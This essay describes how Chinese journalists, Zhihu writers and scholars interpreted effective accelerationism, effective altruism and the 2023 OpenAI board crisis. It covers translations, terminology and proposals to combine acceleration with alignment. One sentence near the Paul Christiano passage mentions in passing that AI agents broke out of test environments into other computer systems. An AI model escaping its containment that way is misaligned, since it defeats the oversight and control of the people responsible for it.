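# How effective accelerationism (有效加速主义) was received in China, 2023 to 2024

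## The two movements, the OpenAI board crisis and the Chinese words for them

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is an American movement whose supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in 2022 in response to effective altruism (EA), an older movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Some supporters of EA see AI as a threat to human survival. On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many commentators explained the dismissal as a fight between the two movements. Chinese readers learned of e/acc from news coverage of that fight, under the name 有效加速主义 (yǒuxiào jiāsù zhǔyì). Over the following year Chinese journalists, writers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, WeChat bloggers and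 scholars explained the dispute, and some disagreed with how it was framed.

### Effective accelerationism

A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced e/acc in May 2022. He later conceded that the announcement had been a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Another pseudonymous account, Bayeslord, co-founded the movement. On 1 December 2023, after the OpenAI crisis had ended, Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer. Verdon had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before starting a computing company, Extropic, according to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*. Anyone who wrote about e/acc during the crisis, in English or Chinese, was therefore describing a movement whose leader was still anonymous.

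In *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds sets out Verdon's argument, which starts with physics. The second law of thermodynamics implies that energy in a closed system spreads out until none of it can do useful work. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that the universe favours forms of matter that hasten this process, such as life, which copies itself and consumes the energy around it. Verdon concludes that the purpose of human existence is to use as much energy as possible. To keep going, Verdon argues, people must release ever more powerful forms of intelligence, first capitalism, which Verdon regards as an information technology, and then artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at any task. Delay would leave humanity stuck on one planet. "Acceleration or death are the only two options," Verdon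 wrote. England's theory is contested, and even if it is right, a description of how matter tends to behave does not establish what people ought to do.

Many supporters do not rely on the cosmology. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov, for example, told Dodds that progress produces the resources to repair the harm it does. The movement's best-known backer, the investor Marc Andreessen, published a 5,200-word "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2023, *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*). In it he argued that technology can solve any material problem, and that preventing the existence of AI that could have saved a life is a form of murder. Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also supported the movement.

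The founders were less hostile to safety work than their slogans suggest. Both Jezos and Bayeslord said repeatedly that they supported alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. Bayeslord called it "reliability engineering" and "valuable work", and added that e/acc wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose". They objected to letting fear guide policy, and to the people they called doomers (who think AI may destroy humanity) and decels (short for decelerationists).

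E/acc had very little formal organisation. Malcolm Collins, a campaigner for higher birth rates who was looking for allies, told Dodds that it seemed to have no conferences, meetings or foundations. He slightly understated its activity, since one engineer organised a gathering of about 65 people and hundreds went to an e/acc club night in San Francisco in November 2023. But according to The New Atlantis, people usually showed support by adding "e/acc" to their online display names or biographies. Adopting the identity therefore took almost no effort and left a public trace, which matters in determining whether anyone in China did so.

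### Effective altruism and the risk from AI

Effective altruism came out of Oxford University, where its founders included the academics William MacAskill and Toby Ord, according to an explainer the news site DailyAI published after the crisis. Its supporters give to causes such as global health and animal welfare as well as to work on AI. The case for working on AI starts from longtermism, the view that the interests of future people count heavily in what we should do now. On this view, if a very large number of people may live in the future, an event that would prevent all those lives is extraordinarily bad, and even a small cut in its probability may be worth more than a great deal of ordinary charity. The argument also assumes that advanced AI could be such an event. That idea came largely from the rationalists, an internet community devoted to logical thought and the correction of bias.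 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the rationalist writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to the risks of AI in 2005. Yudkowsky has since called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, enforced by military action if necessary.

Few people who worry about AI go as far as that, and many of them have nothing to do with EA. In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". Much of the coverage in November equated concern about AI with effective altruism, which left these people out.

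By then effective altruism (EA) already had a poor reputation. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its largest donors, had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. A New York jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's board acted. Reporters readily linked the two stories, as the headline of Roberts (2023) shows. *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* opens by pointing out that both scandals centred on a founder called Sam. Lichtenberg, whose piece Fortune China ran in Chinese, introduces EA as a theory "made infamous" by a crypto fraudster. *Effective obfuscation*, published in the newsletter Citation Needed, notes that people outside Silicon Valley first heard of EA through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall, and of e/acc through the trouble at OpenAI.

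Some critics think the opposition between the two movements is exaggerated. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former rationalist, described it to Dodds as "a family dispute". Torres thinks both sides are absorbed in science-fiction forecasts and maximising value, and neglect AI's existing effects, such as discrimination and resource use.

### The board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise capital, but the non-profit's board kept control of both. In November 2023 the board had six members. Three were co-founders of OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown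 University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. McCauley and Toner had ties to effective altruism (EA). McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures UK, a charity that houses EA projects, and Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement.

The board voted to remove Altman on 16 November and announced it the next day, a Friday. OpenAI (2023) said in the announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chair and then resigned. On Saturday 18 November Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Twitter. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. By Monday more than 500 of roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.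 Nearly all employees eventually signed, including Sutskever and Murati. Altman returned within a week of his dismissal.

Nobody outside the company knew why the board had fired Altman, so some of the press explained it as a clash between two camps. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing*, written the day after the announcement, suggested that Sutskever "may have persuaded" the outside directors that Altman was releasing products too fast, but it also stated that the full story was not yet known. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (21 November 2023) was less careful. It placed e/acc at the opposite end of the spectrum from EA, and its title put effective altruists in charge of OpenAI, although only two of the four remaining directors had clear ties to EA.

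Later evidence weakens this reading. Shear said on taking the job that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part, and that the directors feared Altman was gathering power and escaping their supervision. The fullest account comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarised in 2025. By that account, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and the directors were surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Murati, Toner and Sutskever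 began keeping a record. Two of these complaints involve a safety committee, but they concern whether the board could believe what its chief executive told it. The Chinese writers who explained the crisis in its first days had none of this detail.

### The Chinese vocabulary

| English | Chinese | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| effective altruism | 有效利他主义 (yǒuxiào lìtā zhǔyì) | effective + benefit others + -ism |
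| effective accelerationism | 有效加速主义 (yǒuxiào jiāsù zhǔyì) | effective + speed up + -ism |
| superalignment | 超级对齐 (chāojí duìqí) | super + line up |
| doomer | 末日论者 (mòrì lùnzhě) | last day + theory + person |

A Business Insider article reprinted in Language Log's *Effective X* describes the English name as "a riff on the effective altruism" philosophy. The wordplay works well in Chinese because both names have six characters and differ only in the middle two, so a reader who sees them side by side takes them for a pair even without knowing anything about either movement. 末日论者 is a less exact translation of "doomer", which is rude internet slang, while the Chinese term is a sober word for someone who holds a theory about the end of the world.

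对齐 is the ordinary Chinese verb for lining things up, as in a word processor's command to align text. OpenAI introduced the word "superalignment" in July 2023 for the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years to solve the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Sutskever had both led the team and voted to dismiss Altman, which may be why some Chinese writers use 超级对齐 (superalignment) as a name for the whole safety camp.

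### What 加速主义 meant before e/acc

The Chinese name, 有效加速主义, adds 有效 (effective) to 加速主义 (accelerationism), a word already used in China in two separate settings.

One was theory. Ji Weidong, a law scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, traces the history of accelerationism in *加速主義* (Ji 2026). A party of "Accelerationists" appeared in a 1967 science-fiction novel by Roger Zelazny, but the British critic Benjamin Noys made the word an academic term. In a 2008 blog post and a 2010 book, he used it for the position that if capitalism generates the forces that will dissolve it, one should make capitalism more extreme. The chief example was Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. His essay "Meltdown" (1994) describes technology and capitalism accelerating each other until they reach a singularity and modern institutions break down. Land left Warwick in 1998 and later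 moved to Shanghai. A left-wing branch followed in 2013, when Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published a manifesto arguing that capitalism holds technology back and that technology should serve social change. Lan Jiang's Chinese translation of the manifesto appeared on The Paper, a Shanghai news site, on 13 March 2018. Chinese readers of critical theory could therefore have met 加速主义 as an anti-capitalist programme more than five years before they met it as Andreessen's.

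Writers disagree about how much e/acc owes to this older body of thought. Lichtenberg, following Business Insider, says that its ideas probably originate with Land, and its core thinkers did borrow Land's phrase "technocapital machine". Writers from the older tradition tend to disown it. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses e/acc as rebranded "neoliberalist market optimism", and Noys's *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) defines accelerationism as having a postcapitalist future as its goal, which would exclude Verdon and Andreessen. Ji instead treats 有效加速主义 as a new current within accelerationism, alongside its left and right wings, so the earlier academic meaning plainly does shape how a Chinese scholar reads e/acc. However, Ji's reading dates from June 2026 and is loose in places. Ji says the current emerged after the release of ChatGPT, although Jezos had announced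 it six months before that. Ji also reports that people generally count Altman and even Musk among its important supporters, whereas Lichtenberg had put Musk at the head of the doomers.

加速主义 was also political slang. A September commentary from Radio Free Asia (2020) describes it as a fashionable code word that had spread on Chinese social media over the preceding few months. Nationalists used it to mean that Xi Jinping was speeding up China's rise. Liberals meant that he was speeding up the Communist Party's ruin, and that since nobody could stop the process, it might as well go faster. Some foresaw a quicker return to a closed country. Xi acquired the nickname 总加速师 (zǒng jiāsù shī), "Accelerator-in-chief", which China Digital Times' *CDT Weekly, March 26-April 1* explains as a barbed play on 总设计师, "Architect-in-chief", reform-era leader Deng Xiaoping's title.

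Some people acted on the idea, at least in jest. In May 2020 liberals who normally despised informing on others began sending reports to the authorities, because they thought the public would turn against the practice only once it was everywhere. The National Interest's *The Accelerationists* describes people using the same tactic to report song lyrics that might be unpatriotic and video games that let players break the law. Somebody rewrote the anthem "Socialism Is Good" as "Accelerationism Is Good", which was easy because the two isms have the same number of syllables in Chinese. China Digital Times suggests that the attitude was more often passive, a cynical resignation to events that no one could influence. By spring 2021 most platforms were blocking searches for both terms, especially the nickname, or flooding the results with propaganda that hid any connection with Xi.

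No source shows that this slang affected how Chinese readers understood e/acc. Ji traces the word from Zelazny to Andreessen without mentioning the slang.

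## How Chinese news outlets and Zhihu writers explained the split and portrayed effective altruism

Of six Chinese-language texts explaining Altman's dismissal that appeared between about 18 and 23 November 2023, only one mentions e/acc, and it is a translation from the American magazine Fortune. Four mention effective altruism, one of them under a shortened name. Six texts are too few to show how common each explanation was in such a widely covered story, but they give different accounts of who was on each side and what the quarrel was about.

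### Six texts from the first week

Li Bojie, an engineer, posted *The Story of Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2023) on Zhihu on 19 November. The same day a blogger published *OpenAI:效率与安全的艰难抉择* (2023), "OpenAI: the hard choice between efficiency and safety". The cryptocurrency news site Coinlive reposted an unsigned essay evidently written that weekend, since it predicts more resignations before the weekend is over. Fortune China ran two translated articles. Confino's *CEO被罢免,员工暴动,微软介入,OpenAI到底发生了什么?* (2023), published on 22 November, explained the events in question-and-answer form, and Lichtenberg's *风险大佬论OpenAI人事地震* (2023), published the next day, covered Andreessen's reaction.

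The financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) published the most ideological account of the six around 23 November. The brokerage Futu carries an English version that calls the agency "Finance Association" and Altman "Ultraman". The usual Chinese spelling of Altman, 奥特曼, is also the Chinese name of the Japanese television hero Ultraman.

| Text | The sides | The cause |
|---|---|---|
| Li Bojie | Altman's business faction, Sutskever's research faction, and Microsoft | scarce chips, Microsoft's interests, a quarrel between founders |
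| *OpenAI:效率与安全的艰难抉择* | efficiency against safety | new products that broke the promise of safe AI |
| Coinlive | a profit camp against a non-profit camp | the pace of commercialisation, under unstable governance |
| Confino | Altman's camp against directors linked to "the altruism movement" | unknown: perhaps Altman's other ventures, perhaps philosophy |
| Lichtenberg | accelerationists against doomers | fear of AI, in a conflict built into the company's structure |
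| Cailian Press | effective altruists against believers in the market | effective altruism |

### Chips, products and the non-profit board

Li describes OpenAI as short of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Altman's side wanted to use them to serve customers of ChatGPT and of the GPT Store, a new marketplace for customised chatbots. Sutskever's side wanted them for GPT-5, software agents and safety research. Microsoft also had reason to dislike the store, because it wanted to package and sell OpenAI's models itself, and a marketplace run by OpenAI would have weakened its position. In Li's view, these tensions became a crisis when Altman announced the store at a developer conference in early November. Li adds an investors' rule of thumb that the greatest danger to a start-up is a quarrel between its founders, and that such quarrels are most likely between technical and business leaders. Li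 mentions alignment only as one of the things Sutskever wanted the chips for.

Li also wrongly believed that investors had representatives on OpenAI's board. The mistake undermines his closing warning that outside investors have no emotional attachment to a company and will readily damage its future for a quick gain. The independent directors held no shares, and Microsoft and other investors were among those pressing for Altman's return.

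On first hearing the news, the blogger made a similar assumption, that capital had forced Altman out. A day later, the blogger thought the more likely cause was "an anti-capital force". In this account, Sutskever and Murati had decided that products such as the GPT Store betrayed OpenAI's mission, and had used the board's rules to act against Altman. The blogger found this encouraging because it meant there really was a line and some people were willing to guard it. So at least one Chinese writer sympathised with the safety side without referring to any American movement.

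The essay on Coinlive describes much the same two sides but gives more detail about the company's affairs. After the developer conference, so many people signed up that OpenAI had to stop taking new ChatGPT Plus subscribers, which made Sutskever more anxious about safety. Altman was meanwhile seeking tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign funds for a chip company, and had approached SoftBank's Masayoshi Son about a hardware venture with the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

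The author is mainly interested, though, in OpenAI's governance rules. No director held shares that gave their vote extra weight, so four votes out of six were enough to remove Altman as chief executive and Brockman as chairman, and neither man got to take part. Microsoft, which had invested more than ten billion dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did. The directors could also declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI, which Microsoft's licence did not cover. The author writes that Altman and Brockman had become victims of a structure they designed themselves. Yet the author ends by defending that structure, arguing that OpenAI's value may lie in becoming something other than one more technology giant and that people should be glad to see its unusual governance go further.

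### Translation and borrowing from American reporting

Of the six texts, only the Chinese version of a Fortune (2023) article explains e/acc. Fortune published the English original on 19 November, while Altman was still out of a job, and the Chinese version appeared four days later, after OpenAI had announced his return. It defines the movement as the belief that people should fully exploit innovation and capitalism to bring about radical social change, even if this sacrifices present social stability. Social stability (社会稳定) is a standing aim of Chinese government policy, so the definition may have sounded worse in Chinese than in English. According to the article, e/acc probably drew on Nick Land's ideas, but there is no mention of thermodynamics or the founders' stated support for alignment.

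The translator kept a reply by Beff Jezos accusing effective altruists of having planned all along to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt", but mistranslated some of the internet slang. Jezos ends by addressing his followers as "anons" (anonymous users), which the translation renders as 匿名 ("anonymous"), as if it were a signature. An entrepreneur whom Andreessen reposted had warned doomers that everyone was ready to throw them out of "polite sane person company", meaning decent society. The translator took "company" to mean a business, so in Chinese he threatens to drive them out of respectable firms.

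Confino's explainer lost more in translation. Confino wrote of directors "with ties to the effective altruism movement", which the translator rendered as 利他主义运动, "the altruism movement". Readers who saw 有效利他主义 ("effective altruism") elsewhere that week might not have realised it was the same movement. The translator also dropped "some see" from Confino's description of a technology "that some see as an existential threat to humans", leaving a technology that threatens human survival.

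Cailian Press very probably adapted its article from McMillan and Seetharaman's *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (2023), which the Wall Street Journal had published online on 22 November, though it did not present the article as a translation. The American headline adds that this belief "Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI". Cailian's article opens with the same two claims, that effective altruism had divided the staff of Silicon Valley's AI companies and that this division lay behind the crisis. Everyone it quotes on the movement is an investor, executive or academic in the United States. The imagery is the part that looks Chinese. The article calls the crisis a "palace fight" (宫斗, a popular genre of costume drama) and effective altruism the "invisible hand" behind it. The second image is odd, since Adam Smith's invisible hand belongs to the market, which is the other side in Cailian's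 version.

The remaining writers also depended on American reporters. The Coinlive author cites unnamed insiders and "Silicon Valley media" reports about the board, and Li introduces his account with "it is said". None of the six mentions doing their own interviews. Li reasoned the most independently, but his theory about the chip shortage is his own inference or hearsay.

Chinese outlets have continued to rely on American reporting. In October 2026 the technology site Huxiu ran a long article about an internal talk in which Altman compared ways of governing superintelligence. The article took its facts from The Information, an American publication.

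### The portrait of effective altruism

Fortune China's readers would have learned little about effective altruism beyond its connection to Bankman-Fried. Like Roberts, Lichtenberg and Confino both link the movement to him, and neither mentions giving to charity. Confino also reports the belief attributed to the directors, that AI gravely threatens humanity. The Coinlive essay describes effective altruism as McCauley's cause and as a "flavour" that journalists had noticed on the board. It lists that flavour among complaints about weak and inexperienced directors, but does not give it as the reason for the dismissal.

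A much fuller article from Cailian Press gives the standard definition of effective altruism and mentions the movement's following among people who work on animal rights and climate change. It then explains the fear of AI through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a machine might turn every available resource into paperclips and destroy humanity in the process. The article adds that someone, reportedly an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, once sent thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's logo to OpenAI's office.

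Other parts of Cailian's account are less reliable. It says effective altruists regard open source and decentralisation as ways of doing good and for-profit companies as the opposite. This is hard to reconcile with its own list of donors, which includes co-founders of Facebook and Skype. It also cites mostly critics. Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, warns that its directors' belief in effective altruism may hold back AI's benefits, Altman calls the movement "flawed", and Garry Tan calls it empty virtue signalling. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at Princeton, thinks supporters' fear of AI stops them from accepting outside criticism. The closest thing to a defence is Musk's remark that William MacAskill's thinking fits his own philosophy.

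Cailian claims that three of the four directors who removed Altman belonged to the effective altruist side, and declares that side "completely defeated" because all three had lost their seats. Two of the three, McCauley and Toner, had real ties to the movement. The case for counting Sutskever is that he studied under Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, and that he led the superalignment team. This shows that he worried about advanced AI, but so did many people outside the movement. Even The Free Press, an American outlet that called the dismissal a "failed coup", counted only two supporters of effective altruism among the directors behind it.

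*AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？（上篇）*, published by TMTPost (钛媒体) in November 2026, gave Chinese readers a far better description of effective altruism. In it, the podcast Silicon Valley 101 interviews Afra, a technology journalist who knows the movement's circles. She divides its history into four periods. In the first, the "mosquito-net period", supporters looked for the charities that saved the most lives for the money. In the second, from about 2015, they turned to the distant future and threats to human survival, funded by Bankman-Fried among others. In the third, his downfall wrecked the movement's reputation, just as ChatGPT was making its worries about AI seem less eccentric. In the fourth, the present period, its members and money have spread through AI laboratories, research institutes and Washington.

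Afra rejects the suggestion that the movement's donors have a hidden agenda and calls it a conspiracy theory, since they are open about wanting to keep AI under control. She worries instead that a movement with so much money may begin to decide which problems other people regard as important. She says, for example, that traditional Washington think tanks struggle to hire AI analysts because organisations funded by effective altruists have attracted the able young ones. Afra considers the fear of AI reasonable, but her criticism of the movement goes deeper than anything in Cailian's article.

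Chinese outlets still use different terms for people who hold that fear. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and warned that humans could lose control of AI very soon. CNMO科技 called him a "well-known AI doomer" in the headline of *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), although the article describes him respectfully as a central figure in his field. The same day, a Cailian Press article carried by 东方财富网, *AI对齐专家”入驻OpenAI董事会 立即警告AI失控风险及灾难性后果！* (2026), called him an "AI alignment expert" and put his warning in the headline. The agency's softer tone does not necessarily mean that it had changed its view of effective altruism, since AI agents had recently broken out of their test environments and into other computer systems, and such warnings had become ordinary news.

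### The rival explanations and the later evidence

The strongest evidence that ideology drove the split is that, after removing Altman, the directors wanted to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded after disagreements over safety. Cailian mentions this only briefly. If the directors had merely distrusted Altman, they had no obvious reason to merge with a more cautious rival, unless they needed new management quickly. The Free Press extended the ideological explanation to the staff, describing almost all of the 770 employees who threatened to leave as being "of the e/acc mindset". Confino's explainer suggests a financial motive, because employees were about to sell part of their stakes in a company valued at $86 billion and Altman's departure put the sale at risk. Sutskever also signed the employees' letter. Even if the three directors Cailian identifies as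 effective altruists all voted on that basis, they needed a fourth vote, which came from Adam D'Angelo, and none of the six authors connects him with the movement.

*因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), from the magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志), has since given Chinese readers a much more detailed account. It retells *Empire of AI*, a book for which the journalist Karen Hao conducted more than 300 interviews with about 260 people. Much of it supports what Li and the Coinlive author had written about OpenAI. Product and safety staff had been at odds since 2020, when product staff wanted to sell access to GPT-3 and safety staff wanted time to study the risks. OpenAI decided to sell because of a rumour that Google was about to release a similar model, but no such model appeared at the time. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on GPT-3, left with several colleagues at the end of that year and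 founded Anthropic. In autumn 2022 OpenAI's managers heard that Anthropic might soon release a chatbot, and they had ChatGPT ready in about two weeks, though Anthropic had no such plan.

The commercial explanation describes the background well, but a conflict that had gone on for three years does not explain why the board acted in November 2023. The developer conference came shortly before the dismissal, yet Hao's sources attribute other reasons to the directors. A later Chinese essay by a writer called Sleepy.txt offers a different commercial reading, in which Altman's business model is to present a commercial venture as a holy war for human survival, selling both the fear of doomsday and the rescue from it. If so, Altman was never simply on the side of speed against fear, because he profited from both. But the essay interprets Altman's career and does little to explain what the directors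 knew or wanted.

The reasons in Hao's account are mostly about trust. Murati told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. In one case, Murati and Sutskever had agreed how to divide responsibilities between Sutskever and another research leader, Jakub Pachocki. She asked Altman to keep to the plan when he spoke to Pachocki, but Pachocki came away with a different story. Sutskever began taking similar complaints to the directors. Toner suggested setting Altman specific targets and reviewing them after twelve months, but Sutskever thought Altman would meet the targets and the problem would remain.

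Then Altman fell out with Toner over a paper she had co-written, which said that ChatGPT's release had increased the pressure on competitors, whereas Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude. Altman told Sutskever that Toner ought to leave the board and that another director agreed. When Sutskever checked, that director denied having said so and had not yet read the paper. Sutskever said that the documents and screenshots he and Murati gave the independent directors contained no single decisive proof, and that the directors acted on the evidence as a whole. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises Keach Hagey's separate investigation, gives a similar account.

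Li's emphasis on a personal quarrel therefore holds up rather well, although more people than two founders were involved. The blogger was right that Murati had played a part, which few outsiders suspected at the time, but wrong that she objected to the GPT Store. Safety was also relevant, though this does not show that effective altruism decided the matter. Toner's paper was about how companies compete on safety, and a director who thought AI dangerous had more reason than most to want a truthful chief executive.

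The Coinlive author's explanation, governance, is the only one that accounts for how the board could dismiss Altman so easily and then fail to make the dismissal last. American reporters had noticed the same weakness. Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* (2023) traced the trouble to a non-profit that had begun selling shares in a for-profit subsidiary, and also to "a deep cultural rift". Hao's account adds that the directors had few ways of learning about the company except from Altman. They kept their plan secret so that he could not block it, and they did not hear his side or properly consult the employees and investors whose support they would need. At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, an employee asked whether a particular incident had caused the decision, and Sutskever replied that he could not give details.

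中国企业家杂志 describes the months before the dismissal without mentioning effective altruism. Prompted by Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, it retells the story, which it recommends to people who run companies as a way to consider how much they depend on one leader and how well they have prepared for that person to leave.

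## Chinese arguments against choosing between acceleration and alignment

By 2024 some Chinese academics were treating the quarrel at OpenAI as a choice that everyone developing AI had to face. In *Differentiating Between Artificial Intelligence Development Perspectives*, Chen Haipeng and Wu Qi (2024), of the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, call "effective acceleration" (有效加速) and "superalignment" (超级对齐) the industry's two mainstream views. They think the failure to agree on one is holding back decisions about technology and governance, and they want to combine the two views. Other writers refused the choice for different reasons. The philosopher Liu Yongmou thought alignment might itself be dangerous. In 2026 Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, called it a pseudo-concept, and the law scholar Ji Weidong argued that accelerationism had reached the White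 House.

### Superalignment as the name of a camp

Chen and Wu name the opponents of acceleration after superalignment, OpenAI's programme for aligning AI smarter than people, rather than after effective altruism, which Cailian Press had blamed for the crisis. In *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital governance in the age of AI"), Chen Yun (2026), a political scientist at Fudan University, later contrasted 有效加速主义 with 超级对齐主义, "superalignment-ism", and attributed the second to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its supporters want to tie AI's goals to human values before AI becomes truly powerful, even if this slows development, and they favour regulation and global cooperation. The accelerationists in this account are anarchists who could accept humanity's disappearance as an evolutionary upgrade. Chen Yun calls their view social Darwinism across species and the opposing view humanism, so the comparison is not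 neutral.

Chen Yun also reads the OpenAI board crisis as a battle between acceleration and alignment, and cites a Reuters report that a model called Q* had alarmed the directors. Hagey's and Hao's investigations point instead to distrust of Altman.

Chinese writers did not use the word "superalignment" consistently. The blogger minogame, who works on AI models, attributes superalignment to Altman. The word is also part of the name of the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists as an affiliation.

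Calling the cautious side "superalignment" leaves out the people who want to pause or stop AI development, which makes the two sides much easier to combine. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build cannot compromise with someone who wants it built as fast as possible. But a company can work on alignment while building AI, as OpenAI did, and the founders of e/acc said they supported alignment.

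### Joining alignment, acceleration and co-governance

Chen and Wu propose a "trinity" of alignment, acceleration and co-governance (对齐—加速—共治), based on how AI technology develops. Co-governance means that different parts of society govern AI together. Chen and Wu want the trinity to protect social security while turning research into products more efficiently and raising the quality of economic growth.

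Chen Yun argues more generally against choosing, starting from Max Weber's distinction between value rationality, which concerns whether a goal is right, and instrumental rationality, which concerns how to reach a goal efficiently. People often assume that two goals conflict and later discover that they support each other. Efficiency and fairness once seemed to conflict, as did economic growth and environmental protection until inventions such as the electric car served both. On this view, speed and safety may seem opposed only because nobody has yet found a way to achieve both. The argument has some merit, since a model that behaves unpredictably is also a poor product.

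But until someone finds that arrangement, a company still has to decide what to do. The two sides in OpenAI's quarrel over GPT-3, for example, could both have endorsed alignment, acceleration and co-governance and still disagreed about the release date. To settle such a case, a proposal needs a rule about which aim gives way, a level of risk at which work stops, or a person with the authority to decide. The trinity, as Chen and Wu summarise it, lists alignment first but does not rank its three aims.

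Chen Yun argues that societies need the most suitable technology, which is not always the most advanced. This rule amounts to choosing a side. Chen's example is farm machinery, which spread early in North America, where labour was expensive, but made little sense in East Asia until surplus farm workers had moved into industry. For AI, the article cites with apparent approval the view of California's legislators that new technology should spread more slowly while the technology and the law are immature. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more direct. The interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) has a headline that includes "Better slow than sorry" and presents safety as the top priority.

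In October 2023, a month before the OpenAI crisis, the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative had already called on countries to give development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). In *Good Governance of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Emerging Technologies*, Liang Zheng (2024) also calls for a balance between development and governance without dividing the debate into two camps, and proposes value alignment as the ethical approach, with many kinds of participants. A Chinese policy researcher could therefore have reached a position very like the trinity without having heard of e/acc.

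People who give development and governance equal weight can still disagree about which comes first. A commentary from Fudan University defends an official document that pairs AI development with innovation in governance, but calls development the precondition. It makes the Marxist argument that the forces of production determine the relations of production, that governance belongs mostly to the latter, and that a country without the productive base cannot take part in governance effectively. Zeng Yi would presumably accept the pairing but put governance first.

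Co-governance is the most practical of the three elements, and the term is now common. Science and Technology Daily's *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern* (2025) uses it to discuss the State Council's "AI Plus" policy, which aims to bring AI into research, industry and daily life. In *分布式 AI 治理* ("Distributed AI governance"), Jiang Xiaojuan (2025) explains why the shared principles that governments announce at one high-level meeting after another so often come to nothing. Regulators understand particular uses of AI far less well than the organisations involved, and the commercial incentives to develop AI are much stronger than the administrative incentives to govern it.

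Jiang proposes that willing companies and other groups form many separate communities, each following common rules and using technical means to establish trust. Competition, engineers' norms and concern for their reputations would give them reasons to join, while the state would still deal with AI that causes serious harm. This would give co-governance a working mechanism, but the state would decide the worst conflicts between speed and safety, and Jiang's scheme includes no rule for choosing between them.

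### Liu Yongmou and the question of whose values

Liu Yongmou, of Renmin University, asked in Social Sciences Weekly in early 2024 what AI alignment was and whether it was necessary. The blogger minogame's reply, *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment* (2024), opens with a GPT-4 Turbo summary of Liu's article. According to that summary, Liu argued that it is unclear what AI should align with, because human values differ and keep changing, and people do not live up to the values they profess. Different machines might even need different standards; an AI for pet dogs, for example, should align with the dogs. According to the summary, Liu also argued that an AI that learns by imitation may copy the wrong behaviour, and one that reasons from data may misjudge people, who are often irrational.

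Liu's doubt was not unusual. *Humanistic Considerations in Value Alignment for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Models*, also from 2024, asks what the standard for alignment should be when societies differ so much. It warns that a purely technical approach may create new ethical risks.

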